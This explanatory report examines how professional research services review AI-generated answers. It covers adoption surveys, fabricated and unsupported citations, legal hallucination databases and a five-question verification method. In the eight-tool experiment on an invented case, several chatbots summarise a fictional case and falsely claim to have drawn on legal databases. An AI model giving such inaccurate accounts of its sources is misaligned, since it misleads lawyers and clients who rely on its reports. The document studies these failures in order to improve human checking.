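# Human review of AI outputs in professional information services

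## Professional information services and how AI answers are made

A professional information service is a team or firm that finds, checks and summarises information for people who will act on it. Examples include law libraries, the research desks of companies and consultancies, and groups that write systematic reviews of medical evidence. Their clients are lawyers, executives, clinicians and officials, few of whom repeat the work. A partner who gets a list of cases from her law firm's library may read several of them, but she won't run the search again. A mistake the service misses therefore tends to end up in a court filing, board decision or treatment guideline.

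The work varies considerably by setting. Emily Florio leads the team at the law firm DLA Piper that buys the firm's 200-plus information resources and uses them to do research for lawyers and their clients, according to ABA Journal's *Law librarians are ‘at the forefront’*. A team like hers might hear from an associate who has a motion due on Friday and needs every appellate decision in the state on one point of jurisdiction, with a note on which still stand. A corporate research desk might get a call from a strategy director who wants a briefing on a rival the company is thinking of buying. The director may well have an AI summary already. Jinfo's *How AI is changing research work* (2026), which draws on interviews with information managers, describes stakeholders who arrive with one and expect the desk to add interpretation and context.

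Systematic review teams work more slowly and follow rules they set in advance. They search for every study on a question, screen the results for eligibility, extract the data, combine the findings and grade how certain the answer is. *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* sets out one such job, updating a map of the research evidence on cataract with the review software EPPI-Reviewer and Microsoft's Copilot.

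### Who uses AI for this work, and for what

Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content in response to a request. Most of the professionals covered here now use it. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least once a week, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) describes a broader survey of 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit, compliance and neighbouring fields, 74% of whom used AI tools several times a week. In a survey of more than 400 research professionals in universities and companies by the vendor Research Solutions, 58% used AI daily (Library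 Learning Space, 2026).

Employers lag behind their staff in using generative AI. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people in legal, tax, risk and government work, 40% said their organisation uses it, up from 22% a year earlier. More than half of respondents use public tools such as ChatGPT for work, presumably in some cases outside any system their employer has set up. AI use is even more uneven among libraries. OCLC's *What 698 Library Leaders Are Telling Us About AI* (2026) found that 24% of US academic and public library directors use AI daily and 36% seldom or never use it. Daily use was 67% among directors of large research libraries and 14% among directors of small public libraries. Worldwide, only 16% of libraries report moderate to active implementation of AI, according to Research Information's *China leads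 library AI adoption, says Clarivate report* (2026).

These percentages measure different things, such as whether a person has tried a tool or whether a firm pays for one, and several come from companies that sell AI research products. People who like AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Even if these problems inflate the figures considerably, AI use in legal and corporate research is ordinary practice.

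Professionals most often use AI to search and summarise. Thomson Reuters Institute found that 80% of legal professionals who use generative AI use it for legal research and 73% use it to summarise documents. Among risk and fraud staff, 86% use it to summarise and 57% to extract data from contracts. Review teams use AI mainly for screening. *Niche or Common Practice* (2026) examined 57 protocols for cancer reviews in the Cochrane Library, the main collection of systematic reviews in medicine, and counted 59 uses of AI-enabled platforms, 42 of them for screening alone. Cochrane is now testing two such tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in its own reviews.

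Performance varies by task. The tutorial *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* puts the sensitivity of AI-assisted screening at 87.8% to 95.8%, so at the low end the tool discards about 12 of every 100 studies that belong in the review. Specificity, the share of unsuitable studies that the tool correctly discards, ranges from 44.2% to 80.9%. Tools perform less well at data extraction, where they have left out outcomes and invented numbers that can pass unnoticed into the statistics.

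The newest tools are agentic, which means they carry out multi-step tasks, such as researching a regulation, drafting a memo and revising it, without a person guiding each step. Only 15% of respondents to a Thomson Reuters Institute survey said their organisation uses agentic AI, though another 53% said theirs was planning or considering it.

### How a language model writes an answer

Behind all of these tools sits a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one (usually a likely one), adds it to the text and starts again with the slightly longer text. In symbols, for an answer made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and a question q:

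P(answer | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × P(w₃ | q, w₁, w₂) × …

Suppose a model is continuing the text "The company's revenue in 2024 was £". If the training text contained the figure many times, the right digits get most of the probability. If it contained the figure once or never, the probability spreads over digits that would be plausible for a company of that size. The model picks digits the same way in both cases, and the sentence is equally fluent. Developers train models to reason before answering and to reply "I don't know" when they lack the information, which helps, but the loop that generates the text has no step that checks the sentence against a record of facts.

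Fabrication arises in this way, when an answer presents an invented source, quotation or fact as real. A citation is just text, and a model can assemble one from a plausible surname, title and year. "Hallucination" is the more common word, but people also use it for several other errors. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that hallucinations will persist for as long as next-word prediction remains the core mechanism. That seems right, but it shows only that errors remain possible, and a research desk needs to know how often they occur. Shao cites one study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented, but it covered scientific topics with a broad consensus, and the figure doesn't carry over to obscure topics.

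### What retrieval adds

Developers reduce the problem by giving the model relevant documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software uses the question to search a collection of documents or the open web, then puts the best-matching passages in the model's input along with the question. The model still writes token by token, but the passages shift the probabilities. If the input includes the annual report, for example, the correct revenue figure becomes by far the most likely continuation. The model also cites each passage it draws on.

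A corporate desk's collection may include licensed news and market research. Jinfo's *Content and AI* describes aggregators that now bring content from thousands of publishers into companies' own AI systems. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that retrieval and web search have become standard among the large providers, all of which offer a "deep research" mode that writes long reports with citations.

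Deep research systems repeat the retrieval step many times and divide the work among several roles. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analysed three leading open-source systems and found much the same roles in each. A searcher condenses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. A language model performs each role, working mostly on text that another language model has already rewritten.

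### Why an answer with citations can still be wrong

Sometimes the cited page does not exist. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and research agents of 2024 and 2025. They found that between 3% and 13% of the links neither worked nor had any record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and they treat these links as invented. Other dead links led to pages that had once existed. In OpenAI's deep research tool, 10.1% of links failed, but only 3.5% both failed and had no archived copy. Invented links made up 10.7% of the links from the two deep research agents together, compared with 4.8% from the simpler search tools. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but their definition also counts real pages that the archive never captured, which could make the rates too high. A working link shows only that the page exists.

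An unsupported claim is a statement whose cited source is real but does not back it up. Hirsch and colleagues traced how such claims arise by comparing what each role received with what it wrote. They looked for text that had no basis in the input, relied on uncited notes, had lost its citation or had citations that covered only part of it. Roles that summarised one document at a time did well. In the system MS-Agent, 0.9% of sampled sentences from their summaries had errors, compared with 62% in Nvidia's AI-Q, where the searcher summarised all the results of a query together.

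The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these had no basis in anything the orchestrator had received. The rest were citation mistakes, which complicate checking because a sentence that its cited source doesn't support may still be true and have its real source somewhere in the notes. The study was small (20 research questions per system), and a language model did the grading, matching human judges on 76% of 50 test sentences. But two fixes based on this diagnosis, giving the orchestrator raw snippets instead of rewritten notes and telling it to avoid uncited material, raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

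A source can exist and support the sentence that cites it, yet still be wrong. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Anyone who checked the citation would have found that the story did make that claim. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of deep research agents, added one plausible but false document to a set of records from which an agent could still work out the right answer. Agents often adopted the false conclusion, even on tasks they had solved correctly without the planted document. Stronger verification and easier access to truthful evidence recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, but not all of it.

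### A briefing of forty statements

The usual remedy is called "human in the loop". Practitioners use the phrase loosely, but it generally means that a person must approve, correct or redirect the work at some point in a process that AI otherwise carries out. In Information Today's *Reskilling for the AI Era* (2025), Hanna Parkhots of the data company Unidata says her teams use "human-in-the-loop verification" because internal audits found subtle errors or biases in up to 15% of the AI-created answers in some datasets. Courts have adopted the idea as well. A model rule in New York, available to judges since June 2026, requires anyone who files a document written with AI to review it carefully first. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that such rules treat careful review as sufficient protection when nobody has measured how often reviewers of legal AI catch its errors.

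The phrase also leaves open at which stage the human is involved. For example, a research desk must deliver a briefing on a rival company that the strategy director wants to buy. The briefing must contain 40 factual statements, each with a citation, and an AI tool drafts it. Thirty-eight of the statements are right. One cites a market report that does not exist, which makes it a fabrication. The other gives a growth rate and cites a real annual report that contains a different figure, which makes it an unsupported claim. Both read like the correct statements, and the desk does not know how many errors there are or where they are.

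Two errors in forty statements is an error rate of 5%. If every statement independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a forty-statement briefing with no errors would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The rate would have to fall to about 1.7% for an even chance of an error-free briefing. Real errors are not independent, since one bad source can spoil several statements. At the same average rate, this clustering leaves more briefings error-free but increases the average number of errors in the others.

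A person could step in before the draft exists. Jinfo's *How is AI reshaping the role of information teams?* (2026) describes information professionals who help colleagues clarify the problem behind a request. For the briefing, that means deciding which of the rival's subsidiaries count, which years matter, which databases the tool may search and what sort of source is good enough.

Someone could also step in while the tool is working, by reading its plan, list of sources or notes. An analyst who spots a doubtful market report at that stage can remove it before the tool bases several statements on it. Agentic tools may run from request to finished report without pausing, in which case nobody can step in unless the desk arranges a pause. One US attorney told Thomson Reuters Institute that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far", and preferred to write a prompt and review the result.

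Review can also take place just before release. Jinfo's *Seven priorities for information leaders in an AI-enabled environment* (2026) urges research teams to act as a "quality backstop" where errors have serious consequences, and to separate verification (checking facts and sources) from validation (judging whether the information serves its purpose). By this point a colleague has all forty statements, their citations and a deadline. She can open every source, open some of them, or just read the briefing for anything odd before sending it to the director.

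## How practitioners describe unreliable AI answers

Practitioners' main complaint about AI is that its wrong statements don't look odd, so a reviewer can't catch them by reading a briefing for anything odd. In research work, an answer's credibility, or how believable it appears to its reader, used to go together with its correctness fairly often. A junior analyst who couldn't find a growth rate would leave a gap or write something vague, and a supervisor could spot it. A language model's sentences are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong.

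In the forty-statement briefing, the odds that any one statement is right are 38 to 2, or 19 to 1. Suppose that 95% of correct statements look credible and that 50% of wrong ones do too, as might happen with a careless junior. A credible appearance then nearly doubles the odds (0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9), to about 36 to 1. If 95% of wrong statements also look credible, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1, so the reader learns nothing from a statement's appearance, though she may well feel reassured.

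### Kinds of unreliable answer

The best-known complaint is that AI tools invent sources. *Legal Research, AI and the Canary in the Mineshaft* describes how its author asked an AI tool for the leading cases on financial remedies, the part of English law that deals with money and property after a divorce. The answer included a 1996 case about the principle of fairness, with a plausible title and a citation that looked right, but the case did not exist. The author was suspicious because the courts did not establish that principle until a decision in 2000, which a newcomer to the field would not have known.

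A second complaint is that the source exists but does not support the claim. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2025) describes an AI tool that cited a Court of Appeal judgment involving the Ministry of Defence on Rome II, a European regulation on which country's law governs a claim, and on the legal doctrine covering a state's sovereign acts. The judgment is real, but it mainly concerns time limits for bringing a claim, and none of its 305 paragraphs mentions either point. The tool also got the citation number wrong by three and missed the Supreme Court's later ruling in the case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will still turn up in a database search, and that a quick skim may confirm it comes from a related area of law.

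These errors also include false quotations attributed to real sources. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the AI problem now often appears as false quotes or statements of law.

Some answers are wrong because they are out of date or apply only somewhere else. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that they sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all four. In legal work, the same problem appears as reliance on "bad law", meaning real decisions that a later court has overturned or set aside. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists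 this among the faults that even the strongest models still show when they write briefs.

Missing items are harder to complain about because the reader has to know what should have been there. Williams calls them errors of omission, as opposed to errors of commission, which are mistakes in the text itself. For example, a New York judge named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem with AI-generated filings. These filings ignore outcome-controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeal court. Such a filing would mislead even if every authority in it were real and accurately described.

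An answer can also be biased without containing a false statement. A pharmaceutical scientist interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen, 2026) worried that AI might systematically present animal studies as more relevant to humans than the studies justify. Checking each source might not reveal this bias. The scientist raised this as a possibility and had no measurements showing that it happens.

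The last complaint is about tone. In Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations*, law librarians describe the "unruffled confidence" with which AI tools present convincing fake case citations. A confident tone removes one of the signals readers use to decide what to check, though it isn't an error in itself. Williams connects it to miscalibration, a measurable mismatch between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy. If a tool sounds 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are right, the tone is misleading even though most of the answers are correct.

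Confident prose can hide weak reasoning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of court filings that cite real cases and use confident language, though no lawyer seems to have engaged with the facts or the research.

### Who reports these problems

Much of this testimony comes from small groups of people who chose to speak. Jinfo interviewed members of its professional community and other information industry leaders for its March 2026 report. They said that AI outputs often sound convincing but may contain inaccurate data or fabricated sources. Jinfo's summary does not give the number of interviewees or any count of errors.

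In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa (2026) analysed 19 comments from library workers, collected in April 2026 from Reddit threads they had started. The commenters worked in academic, public, science and archival settings. One of the four themes in their comments was "verification and repair", the slow work of correcting information that is plausible but inaccurate. Jinio and Lastimosa call their study exploratory, and it can only be exploratory because people who answer a Reddit thread about AI and reference work are likely to be those with experiences to report.

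Andrew Cox of the University of Sheffield surveyed the UK library profession, and CILIP, the UK's library and information association, reported his results in August 2025. Green (2025) writes in *Not convinced yet* that ethical concerns were nearly universal and that accuracy and reliability were among the main reasons for caution. The survey recorded attitudes, so a librarian who has caught ten invented references could give the same answer as one who has only read about them in the news.

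Vasu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who use evidence from animal studies, including researchers, animal welfare officers and regulators. All were based in Switzerland, and the interviewers found most of them through professional networks. Interviewees had encountered fabricated publications, incorrect citations and inaccurate summaries from AI tools. One corporate animal welfare officer met so many invented sources that he stopped using AI to find literature. Another interviewee never relied on just one AI tool, fearing that it would miss relevant studies. But one pharmaceutical scientist had largely replaced manual searching with AI tools, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. A doctoral researcher who had used AI to screen several thousand papers found it worse than expected at simple yes-or-no decisions and better at complex ones.

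The Reddit comments and the Swiss interviews come from at most 32 people in total. Librarians who complain about AI also have a professional stake in its being unreliable, since that is a good argument for employing them. Jinfo's *News integrity and GenAI* (2025) advises information managers to present themselves as "quality gatekeepers" when colleagues propose replacing paid news services with AI. Still, similar complaints come from people in law, medicine and general reference work who had no contact with one another, which is decent evidence that these kinds of error occur but very little evidence of how often.

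Counsel's librarians explain that lawyers have always brought them mangled citations, with jumbled years or misheard names, and that an experienced librarian can usually work out which case the lawyer meant. In a recent enquiry, however, they tried every tool they had before concluding that the case did not exist. A librarian can stop searching once she finds the real case behind a mangled citation, but an invented citation gives her no obvious point at which to stop. She will remember such a request for a long time. She will not hear about the AI citations that colleagues found without trouble, so she sees the failures but few of the successes.

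### Eight tools and a non-existent case

In *You're right to be skeptical!* (2025), law librarians Sally McLaren and Lily Rowe report asking AI tools about a case that did not exist. The case was Johnson v Smith & Co, with a citation that placed it in the English Court of Appeal in 2015. Their transcripts, published as Inner Temple Library's *Question-and-response experiment* (2025), cover eight tools, counting the free and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini separately. They first asked each tool for a summary of the case. If it gave one, they asked where the information came from and then whether the case was made up.

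| Tool | Summary of the case | Stated origin of the information | Is the case made up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (free) | Misrepresentation in a property sale | Summary withdrawn; case described as real but about something else | Yes |
| ChatGPT (paid) | None; could not find the case | – | – |
| Claude | None; warned that it might hallucinate details | – | – |
| Copilot | Undisclosed commission in car finance | "Various legal sources" | Yes |
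| Gemini (free) | Secret commission on a car loan | Summary withdrawn; no access to legal documents | Yes |
| Gemini (paid) | Secret commission on a car loan | Legal databases, case summaries and news articles | Yes |
| Meta AI | Law firm liable for a dishonest solicitor | The case name and training data | Yes |
| Perplexity | Undisclosed commission to credit brokers | "Existing knowledge"; nothing in its search results | No |

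Six of the eight tools summarised a case that never happened. The summaries had the parts a lawyer would expect, such as the facts, the ruling and its significance. Meta AI's version included a forged document and a solicitor called Mr Patel. It also said the court applied a test from a real 2016 Supreme Court decision, although the invented judgment was dated 2015. An attentive lawyer might have noticed this error, but the other summaries had no similar error in their dates.

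Four of the six summaries, those from Copilot, Perplexity and both versions of Gemini, described a dispute about undisclosed commission on consumer credit. The tools probably drew on a real 2024 case on that subject, Johnson v FirstRand Bank, because of the shared surname. Copilot and Perplexity both mentioned that case when challenged. Some of the people whom Vasu and colleagues interviewed check one AI tool's output against another's. Anyone who had checked Copilot's summary by asking Gemini would have found what looked like confirmation.

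The second question helped little. The paid version of Gemini attributed its summary to legal databases and news articles, although the fictional case could not have appeared in either. The free version of ChatGPT withdrew its summary, called the case real and gave it a different subject. Only the third question, which suggested the answer, got five of the six tools to call the case fictional. Even then, the free version of Gemini claimed to have searched legal databases, though it had stated in its previous reply that it had no access to legal documents. Perplexity replied that the case was not made up but that its own summary was wrong.

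McLaren and Rowe used only one invented case, and the transcripts show only one run per tool, in early 2025. They did not ask the tools the third question about a genuine case, so the test can't show whether the tools recognised a fabrication or merely agreed with a sceptical user. The test was also unusually hard on the tools because the user supplied the false information. Williams uses the term contra-factual bias for a model's tendency to accept a false premise. The experiment tested that tendency and did not measure how often a tool invents a case when someone asks an open question. Librarians do encounter false premises in practice, however, whenever a reader arrives with a citation that another AI tool made up.

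### What tests have measured

The figure that practitioners quote most often for legal tools is now out of date. It comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that commercial legal research products, including Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. In the version published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement, so the range covers far more than invented cases. Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately.

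The law firm Linklaters runs a benchmark on English law that marks citations out of three and gives no marks to an answer containing a fictional citation. By its second round, in February 2025, the newest models were improving. The testing company Vals AI then compared four products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave accuracy half the weight in its scoring.

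Including lawyers in the test is valuable because complaints about AI seldom mention how often people get the same questions wrong. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports that AI did better overall. On the more complex questions, though, the lawyers scored an average of nine percentage points higher. Several leading legal technology companies did not take part, and the test allowed no follow-up prompts. None of the four products was among those that Magesh and colleagues had tested, so the results can't show whether the 17% to 33% range has fallen.

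By late 2026 researchers were testing whole briefs. Hicks describes work by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Because the cases cited in such briefs are real, checking only for invented citations would not reveal these errors.

For news, the largest test is a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. According to the BBC/EBU toolkit based on the study, 45% of the answers had a significant issue, meaning a problem that could materially mislead the user. EBU (2025) states that the problem occurred across languages, markets and assistants. The rate varied by assistant, and 76% of Gemini's answers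 had a significant issue.

The EBU-BBC study found a significant issue in 45% of AI-generated answers, but it did not find that 45% were wrong. Despite its headline, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports major accuracy errors in 20% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. About 80% of answers therefore had no major accuracy error, and at least 6% had both problems, since the two figures add up to 51%. A research desk still has good reason to worry about poor sourcing, because it can't pass on a claim that it can't trace.

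Chatbots have done better in more recent tests. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false stories. Full Fact found the answers to many of its 22 questions reliable and accurate, and none of the models repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive civic questions. Both sets of questions are small and concern matters of public interest, which journalists have covered heavily, so the results may not hold for requests such as the revenue of a private company's subsidiary.

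### Why a count of court cases is not an error rate

The most cited evidence of AI fabrication is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An error rate can't be calculated from the database, because it provides neither the number of errors nor the number of occasions on which one could have occurred.

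Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, undercounts errors, perhaps by a lot. According to its own page, it includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore omits invented cases that a lawyer removed before filing and those that both the opposing side and the judge missed. Unsupported claims are presumably more likely than invented cases to go unnoticed, because someone has to read the source to find them.

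Calculating how often AI-assisted legal filings contain hallucinations would require the total number of such filings, which nobody knows. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares the 955 US cases known at the time with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and arrives at a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the count covers only the errors that someone caught. The larger problem is that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, which makes the rate reassuringly low but almost useless for estimating the risk to a lawyer who does use it.

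The people in the database also differ from the staff of a professional information service. Most entries involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of entries as classified under litigants without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers or law-firm teams. Lee warns that the collection mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that the percentages don't show which group makes more mistakes.

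The trend over time is more informative than the total, but it can also mislead. In July 2026 Langham (2026) counted 11 US cases for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 so far for 2026, and called this a rapid acceleration. Charlotin's worldwide quarterly figures, which Robert reports, had begun to fall by then, with 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when it was a little over half gone, although that figure will probably rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions. Both readings fit the data, because the first half of 2026 had more cases than all of 2025, and cases were already declining from a peak.

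### Whether practitioners' impressions are out of date

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and says of the total, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." Lawyers may also have checked more carefully after so much publicity, or judges may have tired of writing about the subject. Lawyers' use of AI was growing during this period, so the rate of detected fabrications per use has probably fallen faster than the number of cases.

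Some of the claims practitioners repeat are old. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, two years after the study behind that range first appeared. Williams relies on the same range and adds an equally old finding that general-purpose models answer 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly. Personal experience can also go out of date, since the animal welfare officer who gave up on using AI to find literature will not notice if the tools get better at it.

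The product matters as well as the date. In McLaren and Rowe's test, the free version of ChatGPT invented a case and the paid version did not, though both versions of Gemini invented one. Two librarians could therefore have used "ChatGPT" in the same week and formed opposite but accurate impressions. Few of the interviews and surveys record which version people had used, so a complaint from 2026 may describe a free tool, an old model or the best one available.

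Lee, by contrast, expected better technology to have ended the problem by now and writes, "I was proved wrong." The subtler errors are not new either. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reviewed cases up to December 2025 and found that invented citations were the most common type of error, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Charlotin's entry for Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that made invented citations famous, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones.

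The impression that AI routinely invents its sources therefore seems out of date for the better tools. The evidence does not support the same conclusion about answers that cite real sources that fail to back a claim, rely on superseded law or leave out material. Harvey and Full Fact still found errors of these kinds in the most recent tests, and nobody has repeated an earlier test on the same products in a way that would show how quickly these errors are becoming rarer.

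## What it means to check an AI answer

Reviewing an AI answer involves verification, which means checking the facts and sources, and validation, which means judging whether accurate information is relevant, complete and useful for the purpose. People often treat the two as one job.

Suppose the strategy director wants the rival company mainly for its packaging division and plans to sell the rest. One of the forty statements in her briefing reads "The group employed 6,200 people at the end of 2024." The annual report gives that number, so a reviewer who verifies the statement finds nothing wrong. But 5,900 of those people work in divisions she intends to sell, so she learns almost nothing from the total about the staff she would keep. The reviewer has to know her plans to see this problem, because more fact-checking would not reveal it.

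Jinfo advises information managers to assign the two jobs to separate roles. The advice is based on a community session and conversations with members, not on a test of whether separate roles catch more errors. There are sensible reasons for it. Opening forty sources takes patience and access to databases, which a junior analyst has, while judging relevance takes knowledge of the client. Someone who has spent an afternoon confirming forty statements may also be reluctant to cut twelve of them as useless.

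When several people share responsibility for checking an AI answer, each may assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. In a case involving the company Lexos Media, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five attorneys had broken a court rule by signing filings that included fabricated and misrepresented legal authority.

### Five questions about one statement

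Verification is easier to do, and to hand to a colleague, as a series of questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say this?
3. Is it still current?
4. Does it carry the weight that the answer puts on it?
5. Is anything missing?

The order runs roughly from least to most effort. It also saves work, since a reviewer who finds that a report doesn't exist need not check whether it is up to date. The questions about weight and missing material overlap with validation, because the answers depend on what the client has to decide. A desk that separates the two roles therefore needs to settle who asks them.

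One of the two wrong statements in the briefing gives a growth rate. Suppose it reads "Packaging revenue grew by 14% in 2024, which shows strong demand" and cites the rival's annual report for that year. The analyst confirms that the report exists by getting it from the rival's website instead of relying on the AI tool's link.

She then looks for the figure. The report gives packaging revenue of £50 million in 2023 and £52 million in 2024, a 4% increase. A hurried reviewer would change 14% to 4% and move on.

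The corrected figure could still be out of date, so she opens the 2025 report. It restates the 2024 revenue as £51.5 million, which brings growth down to 3%. In a similar example from information work, *When AI Sounds Right but Isn't* (Bilobrk, 2026) describes a summary of an internal policy that looks accurate until someone compares it with the latest version and finds a recent amendment. At this step, a lawyer checks whether a later court has overturned the decision.

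Growth of 3% might not show strong demand either. According to a note in the accounts, £3 million of the 2024 revenue came from a business the rival bought that January. Without it, revenue would have been £48.5 million, a fall of 3%. The growth figure is now accurate and current, but the briefing's conclusion about demand is wrong.

Finally, she asks what the director would need to know that the statement leaves out. Part of the answer is in the accounts, which show that one customer provides 40% of packaging revenue. Information about whether that customer is about to leave might be in a trade magazine she has not opened, or might not be public at all. She can finish the other four questions, but she has to decide when to stop looking for omissions because she can't be sure she has found them all.

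Rules and software mostly help with the early questions. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that, after filing AI-generated errors, began to require a PDF of the court's opinion for every quotation or parenthetical citation. The PDF confirms that the source exists and makes its text available, but somebody still has to read it. Williams reports that in a benchmark of citation-checking systems, the software reliably found nonexistent cases but did not reliably find cases whose content the brief misrepresented.

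### A correction that changed only the punctuation

A lawyer in Delaware showed how easily someone can fix a citation without checking what the source says. In January 2026 he filed a brief in the state's Court of Chancery after using an AI tool to revise the text. Five days later the other side pointed out that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. He filed a corrected version the next day. In an order that July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the judge, Lori Will, wrote that the correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

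For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the companies they serve. The lawyer had told the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real 2002 decision about the use of corporate funds for someone's personal benefit, but Will found that the principle does not appear in it.

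Quotation marks indicate that the court used these exact words. Deleting them removes that claim but leaves the claim that the court held this view. It also makes the error harder to find, because anyone can discover a fabricated quotation by searching a legal database, but a false paraphrase comes to light only when someone reads the decision. In that respect, the corrected brief was worse than the original. A proper correction would have required reading the decision, then rewriting the sentence to match it, citing a different authority, or deleting the sentence.

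Will ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and whether he had personally reviewed the opinions when he made the correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports the outcome. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had a junior attorney and a paralegal check the citations, then filed the brief without rechecking their work. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Will's July order describes the duty of reasonable inquiry as nondelegable, so a firm can divide up the verification, but the person who signs remains responsible for it.

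### Whether a review can find what is missing

The false quotations and misdescribed cases were errors of commission, which the other side could find by comparing the brief with the decisions. Errors of omission are harder, and Williams argues that reviewing an output cannot reveal them at all. The argument has four steps:

1. To review an output is to check what it contains against the record.
2. An omission is not among the contents, and "nothing in the output points to what is absent".
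3. A reviewer could therefore check every statement perfectly and still not learn of the omission.
4. The only way to find it is to redo the work that the tool was meant to do.

Williams concludes that a lawyer cannot, "even in principle", meet the duty of careful review by reviewing the output. If that is right, a research desk that uses AI must either accept gaps of unknown size or do every search twice.

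The first three steps hold for a reviewer who has only the page and its citations, but real reviewers also have prior knowledge. The New York judge who complained of "jurisdictional slippage" could presumably see the gaps because he knew which decisions belonged in the filings. Layout can also reveal a gap, as when a table gives revenue for 2021, 2022 and 2024 but not 2023. An analyst who opens a source to verify one statement may also find something the briefing left out. Bilobrk advises information professionals to ask what an answer has omitted. This is good advice for experts, but newcomers to a subject will find it harder to follow because they know less about what the answer should include.

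The fourth step conflates finding some omissions with showing that none remain. Redoing the search may be the best way to try to show that none remain, though even a repeated search can miss things. Finding some omissions can be done with less work.

One way to check an AI answer is a known-item test. The analyst lists ten documents that she already knows belong in the answer and counts how many the AI tool found. If it missed three, it has probably missed others that she doesn't know about. Finding all ten doesn't prove that the answer is complete. A tool that finds only 75% of relevant documents would still pass about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), and more often if her ten are well-known documents that any tool would find.

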